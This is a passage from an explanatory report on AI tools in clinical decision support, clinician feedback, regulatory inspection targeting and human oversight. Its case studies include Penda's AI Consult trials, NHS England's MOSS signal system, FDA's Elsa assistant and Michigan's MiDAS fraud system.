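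Public accounts of the trial report different figures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which comes from the adjusted odds ratio and was not statistically significant. A reader who saw only Michigan Public's account would not know that treatment failed for more patients in the group with the tool.

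#### How the two results can point in opposite directions

The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients there will have a higher failure rate even if the tool has no effect. An invented example with two clinics shows this.

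| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic but appears to increase them overall, because most of the patients in its group attended clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment corrects for it by comparing patients within each clinic before combining the results. The trial's model also accounted for differences between clinicians, so one busy clinician with many failures wouldn't dominate the total.

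The adjusted figure is the better guide, because the imbalance between clinics is large and has nothing to do with the tool. However, it is based on only 196 failures, and its interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The individual estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls the estimates for small clinics towards the overall average.

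The trial was designed to detect a large benefit, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool during the earlier study, which would have made the two groups more alike. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike Penda's campaign a few weeks earlier.

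#### Notes, prescriptions and red alerts

The clearest improvement was in the notes. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record more highly when the clinician had the tool, with adjusted odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But Agweyu and colleagues detected no difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, prescribed malaria drugs without a positive test, started treatment for high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Some of these comparisons were very small, with about 30 malaria prescriptions in each group, so they can't rule out a benefit. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool, while the LLM cost 4 cents. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the earlier study may be avoidable.

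The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. These figures cover only red alerts, so they don't measure how often the tool gave a green response to a dangerous plan.

The panel judged that 716 (72%) of the clinicians' 1,000 responses to the alerts were not clinically justified, but the article gives no criteria for "justified". Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they followed it in full or in part in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. The panel may have expected clinicians to follow sound advice completely, or it may have objected to the parts they chose to follow. Without a definition, the 72% figure is a poor estimate of how often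 clinicians made the wrong decision.

### When better notes don't mean better care

Both Penda studies relied on physicians who read the notes but never met the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared that kind of review with the judgement of physicians who saw the patients in person. The study took place at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with health workers who had three-year diplomas. Each health worker saw a patient, wrote a care plan, received an LLM's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently, treated them, and compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which one was the revision.

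In response to the comments, health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%. They overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

After receiving the LLM's comments, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for anaemia and urinary infection that turned out negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

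A person who reads only the notes can judge whether the plan fits the findings, but not whether the findings are complete. Suppose a health worker never asks a woman with a fever whether it hurts to urinate. A plan to treat her for malaria may look reasonable to anyone who reads the note, including an LLM, but a physician who asked would test for a urinary infection. Missing information was only part of the problem in Kano, though. When the researchers gave the LLM the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

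The health workers didn't filter the advice well either. They followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that would bring their plans closer to the physician's. Similarly, more than half of the harmful recommendations from the early version of AI Consult reached the final notes.

The Kano study shows that blinded reviewers reading notes can find an improvement that physicians who examined the patients can't see, so the better documentation at Penda is weaker evidence of better care than it first appears. But the study is a working paper about a different tool, used by less experienced staff who knew that a physician would see the patient next, so it doesn't show that AI Consult leaves care unchanged. A clinic could check whether better notes reflect better care by having a second clinician examine a small random group of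 patients before reading the first clinician's notes.

### Feedback after the event

Comments that arrive after a visit can't change that patient's care unless the clinician calls the patient back. But the clinician can read them without a patient waiting and discuss them with a supervisor.

The randomised experiments with novice counsellors and untrained volunteers, described earlier, found that AI feedback changed how people spoke to simulated clients, but did not test whether real patients benefited. Berry's *A pair of ears in every lesson?* describes an experiment closer to ordinary work, which Demszky and colleagues ran with 224 mathematics and science teachers. Software analysed audio from their classrooms and gave feedback on questions that press pupils to explain their thinking. Teachers who received the feedback increased their use of such questions by 20% compared with the control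 group, though the experiment's figure does not measure what pupils learned. Feedback could similarly target a therapist's open questions, but it is uncertain whether the result would carry over to therapy.

*AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students' Clinical Clerkship Logs* (Kondo, Donkers and colleagues, 2026) compared written comments from GPT-4o and supervising physicians on 161 weekly logs in which Japanese medical students described their work on hospital wards. Ten physicians and ten students rated both sets of comments and scored the AI's higher for addressing the criteria and giving clear directions for improvement. The differences in accuracy, choice of the most important points and supportive tone were not statistically significant.

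The comparison favoured the AI in several ways. The researchers put the five scoring criteria into its prompt, while the supervisors received no instructions on what to write. The AI's comments were almost four times as long, and all 20 raters correctly guessed which comments came from the AI, so the blinding failed. The written comments mainly supplemented spoken feedback, so a supervisor who had already spoken to a student on the ward might reasonably have written only a line or two.

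The AI's feedback responded systematically to what the student had written, while supervisors drew on their experience and knowledge of the ward. If a student writes that she took a good history from a patient, the AI can suggest how to structure the next one. A supervisor who was present may remember that the patient was in pain and that the student kept asking questions anyway. The two kinds of feedback are therefore hard to rank, and the study did not measure whether students learned more from one than the other.

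Berry also cites research suggesting that AI feedback is often more detailed than human feedback but that people are less likely to act on it. Similarly, Penda's clinicians resolved far more red alerts after colleagues began coaching them. This is a reason for the psychotherapy service to have supervisors discuss the tool's comments with therapists instead of only sending them by email.

### Keeping coaching apart from discipline

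Penda used its rate of unresolved red alerts to check whether clinicians were acting on the tool's advice. According to Korom and colleagues, it praised those who did well and coached those who didn't. A manager elsewhere could easily use the same figure to decide who receives a warning or loses a bonus, and there are good reasons to prevent this.

The share of a clinician's visits that end with a red response from the tool is too imprecise to judge an individual. Physician raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was red, and in 34% where it was green. For decisions about tests, there was no clear difference by colour, with errors in about 30% of visits whether the response was red, yellow or green. A clinician with a high rate may be careless, or may have good reasons to disagree with the tool. Penda had designed the tool as a safety net,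 but one clinician experienced it as a grade. The clinician complained that "the AI rates me red" for prescribing injections, even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything.

Higher stakes also encourage gaming, as they do with therapy scores, and here gaming could harm a patient. A clinician who stood to lose a bonus over red alerts could write that she had listened to a child's chest when she hadn't. The alert would disappear, and the next clinician to read the record would believe the chest was clear. She might also accept advice she thinks is wrong. If she always followed the advice in red alerts like those the trial panel reviewed, about 42 of every 1,000 decisions would follow advice the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate.

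Recorded behaviour can respond strongly to attention, as it did at Penda. After the campaign began, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20% among clinicians with the tool, and their notes grew longer. In the comparison group, where the software checked the notes silently, the rate stayed at about 40%. Logging clinicians' work without telling them the results therefore seems to have changed little, while visible alerts, coaching and ranking together changed a lot. The study can't separate the effect of ranking from that of the alerts and coaching, and it didn't test what happens when clinicians fear punishment.

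Not everyone responded to the campaign. Clinicians with the highest rates of unresolved alerts saw those rates rise again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been disengaged. Sending everyone a ranking may do least for the clinicians supervisors worry about most. A private conversation would at least reveal whether such a clinician distrusts the tool, can't keep up with her workload or doesn't know what to do.

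Berry, who trains teachers at the University of Roehampton, has built a tool that gives trainees feedback without monitoring them. A trainee uploads a recording of a lesson, and the software transcribes it and discards the audio. She can edit the transcript before an LLM comments on it. Nobody else can see the transcript or the comments, and the tool stores neither, so she can submit her worst lesson without worrying about what a manager would think. But no one else can check whether the advice was good, and she can remove anything that raises a safeguarding concern before the LLM receives it. A psychotherapy service could not allow the same freedom with a session in which a patient disclosed abuse.

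Complete separation is therefore impossible where patients may be in danger. During the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts. The clinician may never have seen them, because the alerts were unreliable at that stage and the software did not yet record acknowledgements. Anyone investigating such a death needs to know what the tool displayed and when, even if the clinic introduced the tool for learning. The clinic couldn't keep a promise that nobody would ever use the data against a clinician.

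It would be more honest to limit the exceptions to confidentiality and explain them before the tool goes live. In the psychotherapy service, the therapist and her supervisor could see individual scores and comments, while managers could see only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. The service would write a short list of events to be investigated outside the coaching system, such as a disclosure of abuse that nobody acted on or notes that describe something that didn't happen. A senior clinician who doesn't coach the therapist would investigate these events using the recording and the therapist's account. The investigator would not use past coaching scores, because a therapist who had worked openly on a weakness for six months would otherwise have created the evidence against herself.

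Some will object that this protects poor therapists, since a supervisor might see low scores for a year without any single event serious enough to report. The supervisor should still be able to raise a concern based on her own observation of the therapist's work, and the service can then begin a formal assessment with new sessions and human raters. This is slower than acting on the scores, but the decision will rest on evidence that the therapist can examine and dispute.

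### What patients agree to

Researchers sought patients' consent differently in the two Penda studies. In the trial, patients gave written consent after staff told them that an AI tool would assist the clinician, and 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined. The 2025 study relied on Penda's general consent form, which covers research on de-identified data and follow-up calls. Patients had agreed to it in 78% of eligible visits, and the researchers excluded the rest. An ethics committee required no further consent because the study used data that Penda already collected and did not change patients' care.

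Both studies dealt with typed notes. A recording of a therapy session contains much more, including the patient's voice and remarks a therapist would leave out of the notes. It may also contain private facts, such as a brother's drug use, about people who never gave consent. Removing names helps, but a distinctive life story can still identify someone.

Before recording, the psychotherapy service should tell patients that software will process the session, who can see the results, how long the service will keep the audio and whether anyone may use it to assess the therapist. Patients should be able to refuse without losing treatment and to ask the therapist to stop recording partway through. Consent to recording for treatment or training shouldn't count as consent to research. The service should explain disciplinary use separately, because a patient's most private statements could become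 evidence in a dispute she has no part in. She may also speak less freely if she thinks a complaint about her therapist could expose what she says.

If 22% of the psychotherapy service's patients refused consent, the tool could not monitor their sessions, and those patients might be the ones with the most sensitive problems or the least trust in their therapist. A therapist who wanted to avoid scrutiny could also encourage patients to refuse. Having someone other than the therapist ask for consent would help, as would comparing refusal rates between therapists. A supervisor could ask about a high rate, without treating it as proof of wrongdoing, and arrange another form of review, such as a detailed case discussion.

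## Using AI to direct inspections and regulatory review

A regulator with 50 inspectors and 2,000 sites has to choose which sites to inspect. A typical scheme starts with records collected for other purposes, such as death registrations, complaints, incident reports and past inspection results. Software turns each site's records into a risk score, or an LLM summarises them. The regulator ranks the sites and inspects those near the top. The inspector's decision on whether a site broke a rule, called a finding, then joins the records used to produce the next score.

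An error early in this sequence affects everything after it. For example, a score based on the number of incident reports may rank a hospital whose staff report every near miss as more dangerous than one whose staff don't report them. Missed problems are also harder to discover than in the psychotherapy service, which can replay a session that its tool didn't flag, because an inspector can't go back to see how a care home was running months earlier.

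### England's AI warning system

In June 2025, the UK government's *World-first AI system to warn of NHS patient safety concerns* announced software that could search hospital databases for patterns of abuse, serious injury and death. If it raised concerns, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care providers in England, would send specialist teams as soon as possible. The government's ten-year health plan, published days later, was more cautious, saying that a flag "could trigger a CQC inspection", as quoted in Pulse Today's *New AI warning system to prompt ‘rapid response’ CQC inspections*.

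Only the first part, the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS), appears to have launched. The government had promised it for November 2025, and NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced its rollout to all maternity services in December. There is no public sign that the wider system is running, and CQC's plans for 2026 still included upgrading its data platform and exploring further technology needs.

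MOSS counts deaths and compares them with an expected number. It uses cumulative sum analysis (CUSUM), a decades-old statistical method for spotting a change in the rate of rare events, and involves no LLM or other model that learns from examples. Most people would not call this AI, and NHS England didn't in its announcement. In October 2025, health minister Smyth described an early warning system "powered by a real-time data tool" in answer to a parliamentary question (Smyth, 2025, *Maternity Services*).

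#### How MOSS produces a signal

The system initially tracked stillbirths and deaths within 28 days of birth among babies born at term (from 37 weeks of pregnancy). NHS England's *Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) transparency notice*, last edited in July 2026, adds moderate or severe brain injury from lack of oxygen. NHS England chose term births because deaths of term babies are more likely to reflect poor care during labour than deaths of very premature babies, which often have other causes.

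NHS England's *Annex 4* gives the calculation. For each maternity unit, the software keeps a running total:

new total = previous total + events in this period − k

k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (ln μ₁ − ln μ₀)

Here μ₀ is the number of events the unit would have at the national rate, and μ₁ is twice that number, so k is about 1.44 times μ₀. The software sends an email alert when the total crosses a threshold.

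If a unit is expected to have one event every two months, or 0.5 a month, k is about 0.72. In the standard form of the method, the total can't fall below zero. With one event every second month, the total rises to 0.28 and then returns to zero, so nothing accumulates. With two events in the first month, none in the second and two in the third, the total goes to 1.28, 0.56 and 1.84. A cluster therefore moves the total towards the threshold even if it includes a month without events.

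The size of k also determines which problems the system misses. A unit's total tends to rise only if its death rate stays above 1.44 times the national rate. A unit that ran 40% above the national rate for years might signal occasionally by chance, but its excess deaths wouldn't build towards a signal. Staff could see them on a second chart, which adds up the excess over the national rate. NHS England also recalculates the national rate every year from three years of data. If care declined across the whole country, the expected number of deaths would rise too, and units would eventually signal no more often than before.

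#### What "95% confidence" means here

In its operating procedures, NHS England tells maternity teams that an amber signal means a 95% chance that the increase is real, and a red signal 99%. The method doesn't support that reading. NHS England set the thresholds using the average run length, which is the average number of periods before a chart signals by chance at a unit whose true rate is normal. It is 20 periods for amber and 100 for red. If the periods are months, as the monthly expected rates suggest, such a unit will produce a false amber signal about once every 20 months.

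The chance that a given signal is real also depends on the base rate. Suppose two of 100 units have doubled their death rate and the other 98 are normal. In an average month, about five of the normal units will show amber. Even if both dangerous units also showed amber that month, only two of the seven signals would be real, or 29%. For red, one normal unit would signal, so two of the three signals would be real if both dangerous units signalled. These chances are high enough to justify a check that takes a few days, but a board that took "95%" to be the chance that a signal is real would be too quick to conclude that a ward was unsafe.

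The same arithmetic weakens the main evidence for the system. NHS England reports that, on past data, MOSS would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, whose maternity units later had serious incidents. But a unit with a normal death rate would produce about six amber signals in ten years. To judge the claim, a reader would need the dates and colours of the signals at those four places, and the number of signals MOSS would have produced elsewhere.

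#### What it has flagged, and who responds

NHS England has promised a public report twice a year, but no national count of signals seems to be available yet. Individual hospitals report to their own boards. Redfearn and Kelly (2026), in *Perinatal Quality Oversight Model Report (June)*, told the board of Oxford University Hospitals that the trust had received no MOSS alerts up to 30 June 2026. A unit at exactly the national rate would have about a 70% chance of going seven months without an amber signal, so the lack of alerts is mildly reassuring at most. The same report shows that 59.7% of women arriving at the maternity assessment unit were first triaged within 15 minutes, below the required standard. MOSS doesn't measure waiting times or anything else that might precede a death.

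After a signal, the unit's own senior midwife, doctors and operational manager must check the safety of the labour ward, and an executive of the hospital trust must approve their check within eight working days. If the signal is red, someone from outside the trust also reviews the check. The results then go to regional officials, who can escalate serious problems to a national group that meets every six weeks. The procedure does not involve the CQC, although the government's announcement had presented MOSS as the start of a system that would send inspectors.

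Local staff can act within days and know things about the ward that no inspector would. At Cambridge, one of the pilot sites, the lead safety midwife credited the process with bringing senior executives to the ward to listen to staff. But a unit's leaders examine their own unit, and after a red signal they also choose the outside reviewer. If poor leadership caused the deaths, the check depends on the people least likely to recognize it. The regional office could reduce that risk by choosing the reviewer itself.

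NHS England's *Annex 5* compares MOSS to a smoke alarm, which errs on the side of going off. MOSS does not adjust for ethnicity, deprivation or congenital conditions, and NHS England accepts that hospitals with specialist heart surgery for babies may signal more often. It argues that adjusting could hide real failures and that the available data would not support a good adjustment. This is reasonable as long as a signal leads only to a check. If the CQC or a newspaper ranked units by their number of signals, the specialist hospitals would look worst partly because they take the sickest babies.

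The CQC would also have to be able to respond quickly to warnings, because software that updates daily would help patients very little if an inspector came a year later. According to Pulse Today, the CQC's average time to reinspect a provider that it had rated "requires improvement" rose from 142 days in 2015 to 360 days in 2024. The King's Fund, a health think tank, recommends building testing and evaluation into any change in how the CQC regulates. The obvious test of the warning system is to compare inspectors' findings at flagged providers with their findings at similar providers chosen at random.

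### When the software can visit the site itself

A website is easier to inspect than a labour ward because software can go through it page by page, as a customer would. Four UK regulators with digital responsibilities share their experience through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF (2026) reviews a year of their work with generative AI.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested whether LLMs could find "sludge", meaning design that makes it hard for customers to act in their own interest, such as by cancelling a subscription. Staff normally audit a firm's website for sludge by clicking through it themselves. In the pilot, the LLMs took on the roles of different customers and completed many of these audits quickly. However, they misread some pages and gave consistent results only after staff had worked on the prompts. The FCA concluded that people still had to check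 the results.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions on their own, to go through online purchases and record what a customer would see. One target is drip pricing, in which a firm advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees at checkout. The DRCF credits this work with helping the CMA open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred others. These numbers show that CMA staff thought the leads worth pursuing, but the review gives no error rate for either tool.

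The CMA's task is probably easier to automate, because a lawyer can confirm from a screenshot whether a compulsory fee appears after the first price. Sludge is a matter of degree, since a firm may have a good reason to ask a customer to confirm that she wants to close her pension. The regulators test an LLM by comparing its answers with reference answers and passing or failing it against a set threshold. They similarly found that this works best when the requirements are easy to put into words, though writing the reference answers took a lot of time.

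Financial supervisors also use software to review documents from firms. The European Central Bank's Heimdall tool, for example, reads the questionnaires submitted for prospective bank board members and marks points for a supervisor to examine. Because the regulator receives a questionnaire for every candidate, a supervisor can easily read one that the tool left unmarked. Checking what the software missed is harder for a regulator that has to send two people to a factory for a week.

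### Elsa and one-day inspections at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses AI for both document reviews and factory inspections. It launched an LLM assistant called Elsa in June 2025. In its announcement, the agency said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and identify high-priority inspection targets.

The following month, CNN reported that current and former FDA employees said Elsa had cited nonexistent studies and misrepresented real ones. The FDA's head of AI told CNN that Elsa, like other LLMs, could invent material, and the commissioner said that staff did not have to use it. In 2026 the agency introduced Elsa 4.0 and a data platform called HALO.

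Giving an LLM access to an organisation's own records makes it less likely to invent facts. One of the UK regulators built a system that searches an index of approved documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt, but the DRCF warns that this doesn't remove all errors. Access to records also helps less with omissions than with inventions. A reviewer who looks up an invented study will discover within minutes that it doesn't exist, but if a summary of a factory's history leaves out a contamination problem from four years ago, the reviewer has nothing to look up, and the factory may drop down the inspection list. An inspector who relies on such summaries should also receive a list of all the documents about the site, showing which ones the summary used.

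#### Why clean short inspections prove little

The FDA has also begun a pilot of one-day inspections at sites it considers low-risk. A team that spends one day at a well-run factory instead of a week can visit more factories. However, the pilot will be difficult to evaluate if nearly all the inspections are clean.

Suppose that 10 of 100 sites scored as low-risk have a serious problem, and that a one-day visit finds 30% of such problems. Inspectors would find 3 of the 10, and the other 97 sites would pass. The pass rate would also be 97% if only 3 sites had a problem and inspectors found all of them. The pass rate alone therefore can't show whether the risk scores correctly identified safe sites or the visits were too short to find most of the problems.

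| | Low-risk sites, thorough visits | Riskier sites, shallow visits |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a serious problem | 3 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Share of problems that a visit finds | 100% | 30% |
| Clean inspections | 97 | 97 |
| Problems that remain hidden | 0 | 7 |

A site may pass a short inspection because it has no serious problems or because the visit was too short to find them. To find out which, the regulator could choose some of the sites that passed at random and send a second team, which hasn't seen the first results, to inspect them fully. If the second team finds serious problems at 7% of them, the first visits were too short. Comparing the pass rate with that of ordinary inspections at high-risk sites wouldn't work, because both the sites and the length of the visits would differ.

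The regulator should also be careful about lowering a site's risk score after a clean inspection. If every clean visit lowers the score, a site that passes a one-day inspection becomes more likely to get another one-day inspection. Its record will improve each time, even if it has a problem that takes three days to find.

### How inspection counts keep an old pattern going

A similar loop can form when inspections are all the same length. Take two hospitals, A and B, where any inspection has a 10% chance of finding a violation. For historical reasons, the regulator carries out 80 of its 100 annual inspections at A and 20 at B. On average, it finds 8 violations at A and 2 at B. If it then allocates each year's inspections in proportion to the violations found the year before, A will, on average, keep getting 80% of them.

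Every number in this scheme is accurate, but the totals reflect where inspectors went. A manager looking at them would see four times as many violations at A and might reasonably conclude that the extra attention was justified.

The rule also fails when the hospitals do differ. Each year, the ratio of inspections at B to inspections at A is multiplied by the ratio of their violation rates:

next year's B / A = this year's B / A × (rate at B / rate at A)

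When the rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the original split does not change. If B's rate rises to 20%, the multiplier is 2, and inspections shift to B until it has almost all of them.

| Year | Inspections at B, if both rates are 10% | Inspections at B, if B's rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 33 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 67 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 8 | 20 | 97 |

By the eighth year, A gets only 3 inspections, although each would still have a one in ten chance of finding a violation. If conditions at A then got much worse, the regulator would be slow to notice.

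These are averages, and chance can make the result worse. With equal rates, there is about a 12% chance that 20 inspections at B find nothing in a given year. B's share would then be zero, so nobody would inspect it the following year or find new violations that could bring inspectors back. A risk model trained on the regulator's past findings can learn the same pattern even if nobody wrote a rule about counts.

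Dividing violations by the number of inspections removes the distortion. Eight violations in 80 inspections and two in 20 are both 10%, so a regulator that allocates by rates would give each hospital 50 inspections. If B's rate were 20%, B would get 67 inspections and A would get 33. That split would hold because sending more inspectors to B would no longer raise its score.

Violation rates are imprecise when a hospital has had few visits. Hospital B's 2 violations in 20 visits are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%, while the range for Hospital A, with 8 in 80, is about 4% to 19%. A low rate at a rarely inspected hospital may therefore be a reason to inspect it again. Rates are also hard to compare if inspectors choose their visits differently. If they went to B only after complaints but to A on a fixed timetable, B's rate would be too high to compare fairly with A's.

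Random inspections deal with both. The regulator could set aside 20 of its 100 inspections, carry out ten at each hospital on random dates regardless of score, and estimate violation rates from those visits alone. If B no longer received targeted inspections and its violation rate then rose to 30%, its ten random visits would have a 97% chance of finding at least one violation that year. However, some inspectors will spend a day at a hospital with nothing wrong, which a minister may find hard to defend after a scandal elsewhere. Regulators and clinics both face the statistical question of how many random checks they need.

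MOSS largely avoids this loop because its data on births and deaths come from the national birth notification process, whether or not anyone has inspected the unit. Regulators that can find outcome data recorded independently of their inspectors should give it more weight than their own past findings.

### Michigan's fraud system

In the examples so far, a flag has led to some kind of check, even if a weak one, but in Michigan the flag often became the decision. The state's unemployment agency introduced a computer system, MiDAS, in October 2013, partly to detect benefit fraud. When an employer's records and a claimant's didn't match, the software could send the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer, or gave an answer that counted against her, the software could make a finding of fraud without staff looking at the case.

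Some of the mismatches arose when the software spread a person's earnings evenly over three months. Someone who had worked for the first six weeks and claimed benefits for the rest then appeared to have been earning while she claimed. Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar averaging. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their claims ended. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

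The agency later reviewed its fraud determinations from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette's 2018 account for IEEE Spectrum gives the results.

| | Fraud determinations | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of part of the automated cases had put the error rate at 93%, a figure that press reports often quote.

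Human involvement may have helped reduce errors, but this comparison can't establish that it halved them, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Cases that reached a member of staff may have been different from the start, for example because the claimant had replied and there was something to discuss. Human review also did not reliably prevent errors, since the second row includes about 9,900 wrong accusations of fraud in which staff were involved. "Some involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a few clicks.

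The automated MiDAS determinations had a positive predictive value of 15%, about the same as the low threshold in the earlier example of 10,000 clinical encounters. In that example, reviewers opened each flagged record and spent five minutes on each false flag. The MiDAS output might have been of some use as a list of cases to investigate. An investigator could have resolved many of the mismatches by asking the employer which weeks the person had worked. The harm came from attaching penalties to such unreliable flags before anyone had checked with the employer.

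The agency also treated a missing reply as evidence. A person who never saw the questionnaire couldn't explain the mismatch, and the agency counted that towards a finding of fraud. Any regulator that sends automated queries can make this mistake. A firm that doesn't answer an email about its safety records may be hiding something, or the email may have gone to someone who has left the firm. The lack of an answer justifies a phone call or a visit, but it isn't evidence about the records themselves.

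### Sorting reports of drug side effects

Drug regulators also have to decide which reports to review first. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year of suspected side effects and other problems with medicines. A report may describe a death or a mild rash, and it may be a duplicate or leave out the dose. Software can process the text, estimate how serious the event was, match duplicates and move the reports that look most urgent to the front of the queue.

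Bergman and colleagues trained a language model to sort Swedish side-effect reports, and in 2023 they described its performance as close to human level. This is encouraging for most of the work, but testing a model against human judgement limits what the result can show. These reports are collected partly to find unknown side effects, and a model that learned from past decisions may rank a new kind of reaction low because it doesn't resemble anything staff previously treated as urgent.

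As with licence applications, the harm depends on whether staff ever read the low-ranked cases. If 300 of 10,000 reports are urgent and the tool identifies 95% of them, the other 15 go into the routine pile. Even if nobody reads those 15, they may still contribute to the statistics regulators calculate from the whole database. In the European Union, serious reports must reach the central database within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90, so a tool that wrongly marks a report as non-serious could delay it by 75 days.

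The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which brings regulators and drug companies together, published guidance on AI in drug safety in 2025. Under the guidance, human oversight should be proportional to the risk of the task. Software can reasonably match duplicate reports with occasional checks, provided that staff can separate any it merged by mistake. But a qualified person needs to read the original report before deciding that a drug did not cause a death.

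The guidance does not specify how much reading "oversight" requires, so regulators must work this out themselves. An assessor who sees the label "non-serious" above a report may skim the report. Showing her the patient's account before the label would require no extra staff, and the regulator could check whether she was still reading by recording how often she changed the label.

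## Making human review a real check

Assigning a qualified assessor to every drug report doesn't guarantee that she checks the software's labels. If she has twenty seconds for each report, or knows that her manager will question every label she changes, she will probably accept the software's labels, and the regulator will still record that a person reviewed each case.

### What a reviewer needs

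*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a reviewer must meet to reduce risk. She needs causal power, meaning she can do something that would avert the harm. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough to recognise the risk and choose the right action. She also needs self-control, which a tired or bored person may lack, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk. Philosophers usually treat something like the first three as the conditions for moral responsibility, so a reviewer who lacks one of them is hard to blame as well as ineffective.

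A reviewer can have formal powers but be unable to use them effectively. Sterz and colleagues call such powers "pseudo-options", as when a stop button doesn't work or an organisation routinely ignores the reviewer's actions. The EDPS gives an example from Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. Lacking a real choice also seems to affect how people see their role. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

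Access to the evidence takes more than a link to the recording. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, divides access into having the information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A supervisor in the psychotherapy service who sees only a score of 3 for empathy doesn't have the information. If she receives a forty-page transcript, she may not notice the line that matters. If she has never treated traumatised patients, she may notice a long silence but mistake it for a lapse by the therapist.

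The time and skill a reviewer needs depend on the judgement. The EDPS points out that a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Reading a brain scan or a credit file also takes expertise, and extra time doesn't make up for a lack of it.

Reviewers also need a reason to care about errors, and employers can easily discourage them from caring. The EDPS describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, and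 many staff processed the notices without properly reviewing them.

Tedious work weakens motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as focusing on borderline marks. The workshops were small, and the researchers did not measure how many marking errors participants caught.

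Sterz and colleagues say that anyone who meets all four conditions is an effective overseer. That seems too strong, unless "enough knowledge" already includes noticing the error. A rested, well-meaning radiologist with full authority and the right image can still miss a tumour. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Under their definition, an organisation that has met every condition still has to measure what its reviewers catch.

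### Doctors who follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, measured this bias in physicians with access to LLM advice. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

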